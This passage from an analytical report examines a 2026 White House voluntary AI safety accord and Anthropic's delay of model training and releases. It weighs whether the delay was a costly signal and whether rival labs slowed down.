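President Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House on 29 September, two weeks after calling AI's dangers a hoax. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

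The accord resembles part of what Amodei had asked for. Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators in September, and he wrote in November that it "advocated similar steps across the industry". But the accord contains nothing about slowing down. Basu describes it as Washington's answer to the safety failures and sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

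In early December the White House added deadlines to the agreement. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The agreement is still voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline might be embarrassed but would not be breaking the law.

Without the attack and the other accidents, an administration this hostile to regulation would probably not have asked for an accord. Calls for a pause may explain why the accord included outside evaluators, which would be a real achievement for the people who wanted them. Supporters of a pause got very little, and they now have to argue against politicians who can say they have dealt with the problem.

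### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is the best test of whether a company would slow down without an accident forcing it to. News reports described it in different ways. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, wrote about a delay to training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote about releases. CyberScoop applied the six weeks to a release. In fact Anthropic did several things at once, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, sets out:

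- **Training.** Anthropic moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then.
- **Releases.** It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its programs for detecting misuse improve. Some launches have slipped as a result.
- **Staff.** It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work. More than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capability leads.
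- **Research.** For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is replacing some outside software with its own code to make its models harder to steal, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

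Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and described the measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time, so Anthropic could drop the wait after one model without breaking a promise.

### Whether the delay is a costly signal

In one respect, the delay is better evidence of alarm than OpenAI's halts were. Amodei said no incident or specific concern prompted it, which leaves fewer ordinary explanations.

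In principle, the delay was also long enough to affect competition. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), an anonymous critique, predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead when it most needs one. If that is roughly right, six weeks of complete inactivity would use up the whole lead.

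But Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving existing models and finding better methods, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever they learn by then. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about a tenth of a one-month lead, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept up that wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the group expects that the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

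Häggström found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would add only 84 days, even if each one stopped all progress, which it would not.

Investors were not worried either. Anthropic had gone public 11 days before the announcement, raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day. This does not prove that the delay was good for business, because there was other news about the company. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions reports from the previous day that the company's models could break encryption. But a rival motivated only by ambition might well announce a delay of its own after seeing Anthropic's shares rise.

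The held-back releases and the staff moves are more convincing. Anthropic loses sales while customers can buy newer models elsewhere, and senior researchers who move to safety work stop making its models more capable. Outsiders cannot easily check what those researchers work on, although the embedded evaluators could. The package is a moderately costly signal. It should persuade observers that Anthropic's leaders are more worried than a typical company's, but not that they would give up their place at the frontier.

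### Whether anyone else slowed down

Amodei thinks restraint could spread through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the approach but suspects that some candidates mention safety mainly because they think it will help them get hired, which could give rivals a false idea of what attracts recruits. Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, believes the company has probably improved its competitors' safety practices.

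A delay is much harder to copy than an evaluator, because it gives rivals an immediate opportunity. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. OpenAI was probably not responding to Anthropic, since it had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in their essay.

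Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google, both kept releasing models in October and November. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, but by November it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. On 29 November, the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited a leap in Gemini's abilities to self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow down.

Anthropic had not been going slowly either. At the roughly doubled speed METR had estimated, a company that stopped all its work for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had the year before (2 × 46/52), and Anthropic stopped much less of its work than that.

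The field has not slowed, but the year brought several short pauses, which is more than the 2023 letter achieved. Most of them followed accidents. Anthropic's is the exception, and its leaders will have to decide in January whether to extend it. They would give up much more by waiting then than they did in November, because newer models from OpenAI and Google will already be on sale.
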